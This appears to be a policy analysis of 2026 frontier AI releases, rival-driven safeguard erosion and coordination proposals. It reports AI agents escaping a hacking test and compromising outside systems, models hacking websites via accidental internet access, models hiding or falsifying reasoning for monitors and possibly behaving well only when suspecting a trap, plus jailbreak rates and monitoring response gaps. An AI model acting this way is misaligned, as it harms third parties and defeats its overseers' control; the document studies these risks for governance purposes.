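The limits ended in early July. A White House official then denied that the government had given OpenAI a "green light", saying that companies don't need permission, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). That was legally correct, since the president's executive order on testing new models was voluntary. But the government had just shut down the best model of OpenAI's main competitor, so OpenAI had good reason to treat the request as an order.

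Some of the president's allies thought the restrictions went too far. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, warned that the country was abandoning a strategy of winning the AI race through innovation, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). The lack of a settled process was a more practical problem. OpenAI complained that the government was acting before the standards called for in the executive order were finished. Officials who approve one customer at a time are harder for a developer to plan for than a known test.

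### How OpenAI decided to slow Astra

In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment during a hacking evaluation called ExploitGym and compromised systems at Hugging Face. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, while it strengthened its research systems. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said the accident had started a broader change of thinking among AI developers.

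On the evening of 6 August, after a few days of new test results, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. It published the finding the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Without waiting for proof that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold, OpenAI stopped all internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring every use of it as an agent.

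Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported that OpenAI might be the first frontier developer to commit to slowing a model's release because of its hacking ability, so the company had little precedent to follow. A White House official said OpenAI had told the administration of the delay voluntarily. That same week, however, the administration was briefing companies on its plans to review models before release. After June, any developer with a model like Astra had to expect questions, and a company that slowed its release voluntarily was less likely to be ordered to do so.

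OpenAI described its new measures on 18 August. It had put its largest planned run of reinforcement learning on hold. It required stronger isolation for code that its models wrote, and it was rearranging its networks so that a single break-in would not give a model access to the internet. Classifiers inspected the model's internal activity at every step and passed anything suspicious to larger AI investigators.

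Once this system detects a problem, OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to either establish that the alert is a false alarm or pause the activity. A fast agent could still do a lot of damage in that hour. The monitoring also takes about a fifth as much computing as the work being monitored, so a competitor that skips it saves a good deal of money.

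### What changed before Astra's release

When OpenAI released Astra, it had stronger evidence than in August that the model was dangerous. On 1 September, the company declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious browser flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during that test it discovered and used two previously unknown flaws. Working with experts, it also built an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a single file.

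OpenAI released the model two days later, 27 days after its first warning, because it had come to trust the safeguards. On a set of jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests and Sol refused 59%. At those rates, 85 of every 1,000 such requests would get past Astra's own training and 410 would get past Sol's, leaving the outer classifiers to stop them. If the classifiers caught 99% of those, about one of the original 1,000 requests would succeed with Astra and four with Sol. The real numbers could be higher, because requests that get past the model may also be unusually likely to get past the classifiers.

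OpenAI also tested whether Astra would repeat the behaviour that had led to the break-in at Hugging Face. It turned the hardest ExploitGym tasks into a trap, in which a model could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. Without the usual safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. As with attacks on safeguards, a score of zero is stronger evidence when it comes from more tests.

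Astra might also behave well only where it suspects a trap. OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to put incriminating information in it, which makes it harder to tell when Astra suspects a trap. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, which was probably more like real use, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, a clear improvement but still well above zero.

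Most of these results compare Astra with Sol. They show that OpenAI had made progress, but the company still had to decide whether the remaining risk was small enough, and its framework doesn't define that threshold. As a precaution, OpenAI released the general model to the public but gave the advanced hacking abilities first to a small group of testers, with more defenders to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Several developers had already restricted their models in similar ways.

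| Model | Limited access from | First users | Who wanted the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 April | Partners that maintain important software | Anthropic |
| Mythos 5 | 9 June | A small number of Glasswing partners | Anthropic |
| Mythos 5 after the export controls | 26 June | More than 100 US companies and federal agencies | US government |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June | 20 approved partners | US government |
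| Astra's advanced hacking abilities | 3 September | A small group of testers | OpenAI |

A shared practice of restricting launches was forming, partly under pressure from Washington. There were five restricted launches in five months, but the government had wanted the limit in two of them, so those two are little evidence of what developers thought. By September, Google also kept its most capable hacking configurations behind a separate level of access, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*.

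OpenAI may have copied the division between a public model and a restricted one from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It also began testing models for misalignment before internal use, as Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview. But OpenAI's own evidence would have justified both measures even if Anthropic had never tried them. OpenAI had been strengthening its hacking safeguards with each launch since February, and the July accident alone was reason enough to test models earlier.

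### Why Anthropic did not pause in August

Anthropic published its Risk Report on 14 August, a week after OpenAI's warning. It had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, but according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, its position was that it did not need to pause work on its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in the report. Axios noted that the companies had swapped roles, since Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious in public.

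The companies disagreed partly because their frameworks differed. OpenAI slowed down because Astra might have crossed its threshold for hacking, while Anthropic's framework had no such threshold. Nobody had published a rating of Mythos 5 on OpenAI's scale, so the two decisions don't show that Anthropic's models were less dangerous.

Their accidents also differed. OpenAI's models had escaped from a closed environment, whereas Anthropic's had attacked outside systems after staff accidentally left them connected to the internet. Anthropic's case raises doubts about its monitoring, though it may sound less alarming. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, the models had this unintended access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, and Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. Britain's AI Security Institute separately documented 19 unauthorised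 actions by the two companies' models during hacking tests. Axios reported that most involved Mythos 5 and two involved GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic's attitude to rivals also mattered. In February, it gave up its commitment to pause, arguing that the world could become less safe if one developer stopped while others with weaker protections continued. That argument was less persuasive by August because Anthropic's closest competitor had slowed down. An analyst quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) thought Anthropic would probably be the first to build AI with general human-level ability if it alone kept going.

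OpenAI had the better-supported position that month. After its containment failed, it stopped some work to make repairs. Anthropic relied on a claim that its safeguards would catch serious misbehaviour, although it had recently failed to notice a great deal of unintended internet access. It also admitted that it was less confident in its assessment of its newest internal model than in earlier reports. METR's October review suggests that Anthropic may have reached the right conclusion on weak evidence.

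OpenAI, too, had motives other than the evidence. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, called the pause a legitimate effort but told Axios that more of the company's researchers would have left without it. OpenAI had recently lost its head of safety systems and several other senior safety staff. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that what matters is whether a developer takes enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, however long that takes. By that test, outsiders can learn little from the length of OpenAI's pause unless they know what the company had to achieve before ending it.

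The two companies' approaches to release diverged further in early September. While OpenAI prepared a cautious launch of Astra, Anthropic updated Fable and Mythos to answer complaints about cost, data sharing and excessive refusals, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The updated models had the strongest hacking abilities Anthropic had ever released. Both companies were preparing to sell shares, so such preparations are compatible with either tightening or loosening a release.

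### The option of releasing nothing

Anthropic's August report also revealed Model 2, which the company had no plans to release and described as one of many exploratory versions it trains for its own use. Staff used it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. On a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, according to *Anthropic Risk Report*. The commentary suggests that Anthropic may have kept the model back because it was specialised, because it was dangerous or because a release would have helped competitors. Outsiders can't tell which, and the decision was a safety precaution only if the reason was danger.

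By November, some employees wanted the strongest models to be kept for internal use as a rule. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said the companies had models far more powerful than those on sale, and that many employees no longer believed the unreleased models could be released safely. In internal tests, these models had been difficult or impossible to control. Some had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

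Mills's interviews can't show how common these fears are, because worried employees have more reason to talk to a journalist. But the people interviewed know about tests that outsiders can't see, and much of what they described fits what the companies have published. OpenAI, for example, had already admitted that Astra's reasoning was becoming harder to monitor. Some interviewees also feared that executives would put profits before safety. If a company is ignoring its own evidence, its staff may be the only people able to report it.

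Keeping a model internal prevents customers from misusing it, which is a large benefit when the main danger is hacking or biological weapons. The public can still gain from the model. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and anyone can read the proof without access to the model. Mills reports a proposal that companies extend this approach by keeping their strongest models to themselves and selling products based on them for business, science and mathematics.

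Withholding a model from release does much less about what the model might do by itself. The models that broke into Hugging Face were unreleased and did their damage during an internal test. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of its models. Anthropic had delayed the early training of one recent model to improve security, and OpenAI told Mills that new safety requirements might slow its releases.

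Keeping a model internal can remove one danger while increasing another. Suppose, as an invented example, that a general release would cause 10 units of expected harm: 6 from misuse by customers, 3 from the model's own actions inside the company and 1 from theft of its weights. Keeping the model internal removes the 6. But if the company then puts the spare computing power into its own research and uses the model twice as heavily, the harm from the model's own actions rises from 3 to 6. The total falls only to 7, and fewer outsiders can notice when something goes wrong.

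A developer should therefore assess internal use as a form of release, with separate tests and limits on what the model may access. Anthropic's 24-hour review and OpenAI's checks before internal use are early versions of this. Sometimes the assessment will count against using the model at all. If a company withholds a model from customers because it can't control the model, the same evidence is a reason not to let it write the company's own code or help train its successor. Some of the people Mills interviewed have drawn that conclusion and want the companies to stop training new models altogether.

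## What to do when a competitor releases first

A developer may finish its assessment, decide on a cautious release and then learn that a rival has just made a similar model available to everyone. The developer can loosen its plans, tighten them or leave them unchanged. Several developers have written rules for this situation, but their behavior shows more than these rules do about the pressure they are under.

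### How developers have responded to rivals

Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, but had offered the public only limited demonstrations. In January 2023, The New York Times reported on an internal presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept when releasing AI. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February and opened it to people on a waiting list in the United States and Britain on 21 March. This is fairly good evidence that Google released Bard because it had decided to accept more risk after a competitor's release, not because it had found that its model was less risky than it had thought.

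The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. Eleven days later, OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models and needed a new strategy, though he added that some colleagues disagreed and that it wasn't the top priority. OpenAI announced at the end of March that it would publish an open-weight model, and it released gpt-oss in August. Altman didn't say that DeepSeek had changed his mind, so the evidence for a link is partly the timing. OpenAI may have copied DeepSeek in publishing weights, but it spent part of the six months between Altman's post and the release on its own worst-case tests.

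OpenAI restricted its hacking models in 2026, after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, but only the timing suggested imitation. OpenAI said it restricted GPT-5.6 because the government asked it to, and Astra because of its own test results.

Imitation has also raised standards. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, hoping to start a "race to the top". It says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. OpenAI's came out that December, but Google DeepMind's took eight months. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for GovAI, Williams and Freund agree that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's.

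Clauses that take competitors into account spread in a similar way. The first frameworks from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had none. Anthropic broadened its own clause in October 2024, and by April 2025 Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI had all published frameworks that took other companies' models into account in some form. The companies may have copied one another, but a 2024 summit in Seoul could also explain the timing. Many developers promised there to publish a framework by February 2025, so several of them were working on the same problem at once.

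### What the written rules allow

Thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them considered risk relative to competitors' models. The table summarises the versions in force at the time.

| Company | Date of version | What other companies' models can change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025 | The safeguards it requires in an area where a rival has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards |
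| Anthropic | May 2025 | The safeguards it requires, if a rival passes a threshold or is about to pass one without equivalent measures |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | How securely it guards a model's weights, if public models with weaker security can do much the same |
| Meta | February 2025 | Whether a model counts as critical at all |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | How much ability it considers a model to add to existing tools, including open-weight models |
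| Amazon | February 2025 | How much help it considers a model to give beyond existing tools, which may include other models |

Meta's wording gives rivals' models the most influence over release decisions. A model reaches Meta's critical threshold only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". If two companies release models that could each help someone cause the same catastrophe, neither model meets that definition. By the same reasoning, if two gunmen each fire a fatal shot at the same moment, as in Parfit's example, neither would be responsible for the death.

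OpenAI sets the most detailed conditions for lowering safeguards in response to a rival. It must first rigorously confirm that the rival has developed or released such a model without comparable safeguards. It may then lower its own safeguards only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm and it publicly acknowledges the change. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim.

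But a rival's release can affect OpenAI's decisions without triggering these conditions. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it routinely considers the baseline risk from other companies' models. If the group accepts a weaker safeguard for a new model because similar models are already public, it could treat this as an ordinary judgement, and outsiders might never hear of it.

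In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its use of its protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September but still said that some safeguards have much less social value unless the whole industry applies them.

Developers can follow a code of practice to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. Williams and colleagues read it as letting a developer compare its model with open-weight models when deciding how securely to guard its weights. That makes sense, since a thief gains little by stealing a model no better than one anybody can download. They found it less clear whether the same comparison can justify weaker safeguards against misuse. One of them, Markus Anderljung, was a vice-chair in the drafting of the code, so the ambiguity is probably in the text itself.

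### Anthropic's changing exception

Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly malicious developer racing towards an imminent global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. Anthropic would first have consulted the government. The October 2024 version allowed loosening in much less extreme circumstances. If another developer's disregard for safeguards posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards because it would add little to the total risk. It would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

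Before the rewrite of February 2026, as Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic started with strong future safeguards that it might lower if competitors had weaker ones. It now starts with a lower level and promises to go further only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. It kept the safeguards it already had. Version 3.4, from July 2026, sets out three situations in which competitors affect what Anthropic must do. "Highly capable" refers to a model over Anthropic's threshold for automated research.

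| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay development and release as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to one, can make such an argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it does |
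| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

None of these commitments permits Anthropic to weaken an existing safeguard because a rival has. But the two commitments to delay leave a large gap between them. Suppose Anthropic and three competitors are all close to a highly capable model, and two of the competitors are careful while the third is careless. Anthropic has no clear lead and can't claim that every competitor is safe, so neither commitment requires it to delay, even though only one competitor is careless.

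Anthropic partly addressed this in April 2026 by adding that it might pause in other situations. In the July version, it states that it would "strongly consider" doing so. Outsiders could not show that Anthropic had broken this statement of intent.

The policy also requires Anthropic to explain more when it relies on its rivals' behaviour. If it finds that the industry as a whole is imposing a high risk and goes ahead partly because others pose that risk anyway, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. When the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also give their approval. These requirements make it slower and more embarrassing for Anthropic to justify going ahead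 by pointing to its rivals.

### Whether pausing alone makes the world less safe

Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause because the total danger depends on what every developer does. It argues that if one company stopped to build safeguards while others continued without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company that stopped would also no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

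It also argued that no single company can put some safeguards in place alone. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that security against top-priority operations by the most capable attackers is not currently possible and will probably require help from the national security community. A company that had promised such security before going further might have to stop indefinitely.

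Williams and Freund at first reacted rather negatively to the change but came to see it more favourably. They compare three choices. Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, though it believed pausing would leave it behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, but then it would have had a reason to describe its added risk as small even when it wasn't. Or it could admit that it would not pause alone and publish more about its risks. They prefer the honest admission, partly because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause.

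Williams and Freund also think the old promise had some value. Breaking it would have damaged Anthropic's reputation and might have brought in regulators. Keeping it would have required a sacrifice that made the company's warning credible, which might have moved governments to act. A report that calls the risk unacceptable while the company carries on is much easier to ignore. They also fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without becoming more transparent. They argue that if Anthropic believes only collective action can work, it should push harder for regulation than it has.

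Anthropic's argument applies best to a long halt in training. A company that only delays a release still has the model and can study it, so it mainly loses revenue and experience with users. A short delay is also unlikely to let careless developers take the lead unless they are very close behind. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first warning, when the best open-weight models were months behind in hacking ability. If the closest rival has good safeguards, falling behind it costs the developer money but does little harm to anyone else.

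The argument therefore depends on facts that a developer can estimate, such as how long the pause would last and how far behind the nearest careless rival is. A company that uses this argument should publish its estimates. Otherwise any company, even a careless one, could justify never pausing by pointing to a more careless rival.

### How standards erode

If every developer adjusts its safeguards to those of its competitors, one company can lower its safeguards and the rest will follow to avoid a disadvantage. Williams and colleagues call this sudden fall in standards a "race to the bottom". They also describe a gradual "boiling frog" dynamic, in which many small reductions add up without anyone noticing.

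In a hypothetical example of the sudden kind, five companies each face 1,000 serious attempts at misuse a year, and their safeguards stop 99 in every 100. One company weakens its safeguards and stops only 90 in 100. The other four then lower theirs to 91 in 100, so that each is still stricter than the first company.

| Situation | Successful attempts a year |
|---|---|
| All five companies stop 99 in 100 | 50 |
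| One company drops to 90 in 100 | 140 |
| The other four drop to 91 in 100 | 460 |

The company that moved first adds 90 successful attempts, and the four that respond add 320. The four companies' safeguards would probably have prevented many attacks, because Williams and colleagues found that misusers don't always know which model would help them most or find it easy to switch. This finding weakens a defense the four could offer, that attackers would all have moved to the weakest service anyway and there would have been 500 successes whatever the four did.

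Many small increases in risk can do as much damage as one large one. Suppose ten developers each make one change a month that raises the total risk by 1%. After a year, their 120 changes have multiplied the total risk by 1.01^120, or about 3.3. Each developer's changes alone would have raised it by less than 13%. Few safety tests could reliably detect a 1% change, so every developer could sincerely report that it had found no meaningful increase.

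A gradual decline in a company's safety standards is harder for journalists, regulators and its own staff to object to than a sudden one, because there is no single day when they can see that something has changed. To notice it, someone has to compare current standards with those at a fixed point in the past, as Alaga and Chen's criticism of moving baselines also implies.

### Which conditions on matching would help

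Most proposals for preventing this erosion restrict when a company may match a weaker rival. An obvious requirement is that the company first verify the rival's weakness, as OpenAI promises to do. The company has to establish what the rival's model can do, how good the rival's safeguards are, and how much total risk would rise if the company lowered its own safeguards. If it has an 80% chance of being right about each, and the errors are independent, it has only about a 51% chance of being right about all three.

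Those chances may be too high. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it had full access to the model but had not yet determined whether the model had crossed a threshold. Williams and colleagues add that competitive pressure can bias a company towards overrating its own safeguards and underrating its rivals'. An outside tester with access to both companies' models, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, would be better placed to make the comparison.

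Staying stricter than the rival is not enough by itself. The four companies that dropped to stopping 91 in 100 attempts were still stricter than the rival, but they more than tripled the number of successful attempts. A fixed minimum works better. If the four had promised to stop at least 97 in 100, the total would have risen to 220 instead of 460. The developer should base the minimum on the harm it is trying to prevent, because a minimum tied to competitors' standards gives no protection when those standards fall.

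Disclosure helps outsiders object and lets customers and regulators see that standards are falling, but other companies can also take it as permission to follow. Williams and colleagues warn that a company that recognised a risk, protected against it and later weakened the protection could struggle to claim in court that the harm was unforeseeable. This gives a company a reason to keep quiet about such a change, so voluntary disclosure may fail when it is needed most.

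OpenAI's conditions also lack an end date. If the rival repairs its safeguards a month later, the clause doesn't require OpenAI to restore its own. A developer could easily fix this by having any reduction in safeguards expire after, say, 90 days unless its board renews it based on new evidence. Without such a rule, each mistake by one company can lower standards at its rivals, and those standards can stay low after the company corrects the mistake.

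A cap on total risk would deal directly with gradual erosion. In the example with ten developers, a cap set at 1.5 times the original risk would stop further increases after about four months. No single company can see the total, so someone would have to collect data from all ten, estimate the risk and decide who may use the remaining room under the cap. Allocating that room first come, first served would reward developers that hurried. A cap therefore needs a regulator or a joint body with real authority, although any company can limit the absolute risk from its own models in the meantime.

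### Agreeing on limits together

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that automated AI research might advance capabilities faster than people could understand or control them, and that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

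In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) described the letter's request as preparation for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary. Willison (2026) reported that the letter had 1,324 signatures by early August. The signers included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, commented that developers should start designing such mechanisms themselves, before the government gets involved.

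Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes an OpenAI statement accepting that the world may at some point need to pace AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman made a similar remark on a podcast after the break-in at Hugging Face.

If the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, as that headline suggests, such statements change little, but in a stag hunt they could change a lot. A public statement signed by the leaders of competing companies gives each company some reason to trust that the others would hold back too. Schulman signed for a related reason, to help establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed.

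In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. A perplexity of 4 means the model's prediction of what comes next is as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely options, so a lower figure is better. Each company would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, presented the proposal as a possible way to coordinate a slowdown.

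Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures, although he acknowledged that they give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). From these figures, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated for METR that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast. If developers had set a limit at every fall of 0.022, they would have reached about one limit a year at the old pace, but would reach one about every seven weeks at the new pace. They would have to prove their safeguards that quickly or wait.

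On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made the idea company policy in the OpenAI essay *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, with proof of sufficient safeguards before each further step. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want AI developers to agree on these limits. In a short commentary on the essay, also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits".

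That is too dismissive, since a limit that moves only after a company passes a demanding test is still a limit. But Downes has identified the proposal's weak point, which is that if companies can decide for themselves what counts as sufficient, they will move the limits whenever they want. The proposal needs milestones that outsiders can check and that are written down before any company reaches them.

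Anthropic replied within days in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing its own figures and offering to work on shared measures. Kaplan called the measure an excellent research tool but warned that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. He also pointed out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code.

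A release rule based on a perplexity limit would have given the same result for GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, because they share a base model. Yet Z.ai thought only GLM-5.3 was good enough at hacking to need a delay. The rule also could not have helped Anthropic choose between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for public release, because those two differ only in their safeguards.

Companies would also have to measure perplexity on the same text, because a model's score depends heavily on how predictable the text is. OpenAI used a private sample of its own code. A neutral body could keep a shared sample secret and run the measurements, which would also make cheating harder. Competition law might restrict agreements between rivals to hold back products, which is another reason to involve governments.

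Any agreement would also have to cover enough developers. If only the American companies paused and Moonshot kept up its pace, Moonshot would catch up with their public models in about three months, based on Raschka's estimate of the lag. That could still be enough time to fix a serious fault, but a longer pause would need China's cooperation.

### The day a rival releases

Until developers have joint limits, each has to handle a rival's release by itself. It will make a better decision if it has settled the procedure beforehand, while nobody is worried about losing customers. A sensible sequence would be:

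1. Change nothing on the first day. Keep the current safeguards, tests and launch date. If the rival's model puts people in danger, warn those who can defend against it and help them immediately.
2. Find out what the rival has released, to whom, and with which safeguards. Test its dangerous abilities directly, and ask the rival or a tester that both companies use about anything that customers can't see.
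3. Compare the findings with the verdict on one's own model, which should already be in writing. Change the verdict only because of new evidence about safety. The launch itself is such evidence only if the rival tested its model well and the two releases are similar.
4. Estimate again what one's own release would add, both to the risk that exists today and to the risk in a fixed earlier year. A rival's hosted service does not justify publishing weights.
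5. Write down separately what waiting would cost in revenue and customers. The board may weigh that cost, but the safety staff should leave it out of their assessment.
6. Check whether the rival has a better safeguard or a more careful form of release, and copy it if the cost is reasonable.
7. Lower a safeguard only if an outsider has confirmed the comparison, the result stays above a fixed minimum and the board has approved the change. Announce the reduction and give it an end date.
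8. Choose the narrowest release that keeps most of the benefit, and set a date for reviewing it.

Suppose a rival opens a similar model to everyone on day 40 of the 90-day trial at Birch, the invented company with the weak safeguards. Birch's testers have tried 130 times to get past the repaired safeguards and failed each time. Birch planned to widen access after 300 failed attempts, but its sales staff now want to launch at once, pointing out that nothing has gone wrong so far.

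If the safeguards still let through 1 attempt in 100, the chance that they would block every attempt is about 27% over 130 attempts but only about 5% over 300. If Birch launched on day 40, it would therefore be accepting much weaker evidence than it had thought necessary before its rival's release. If Birch wants to launch sooner than planned, it can hire more testers and finish the remaining 170 attempts in two weeks. It would then have to decide openly whether the rest of the 90 days were still needed, for example to reveal misuse that testers wouldn't think of.
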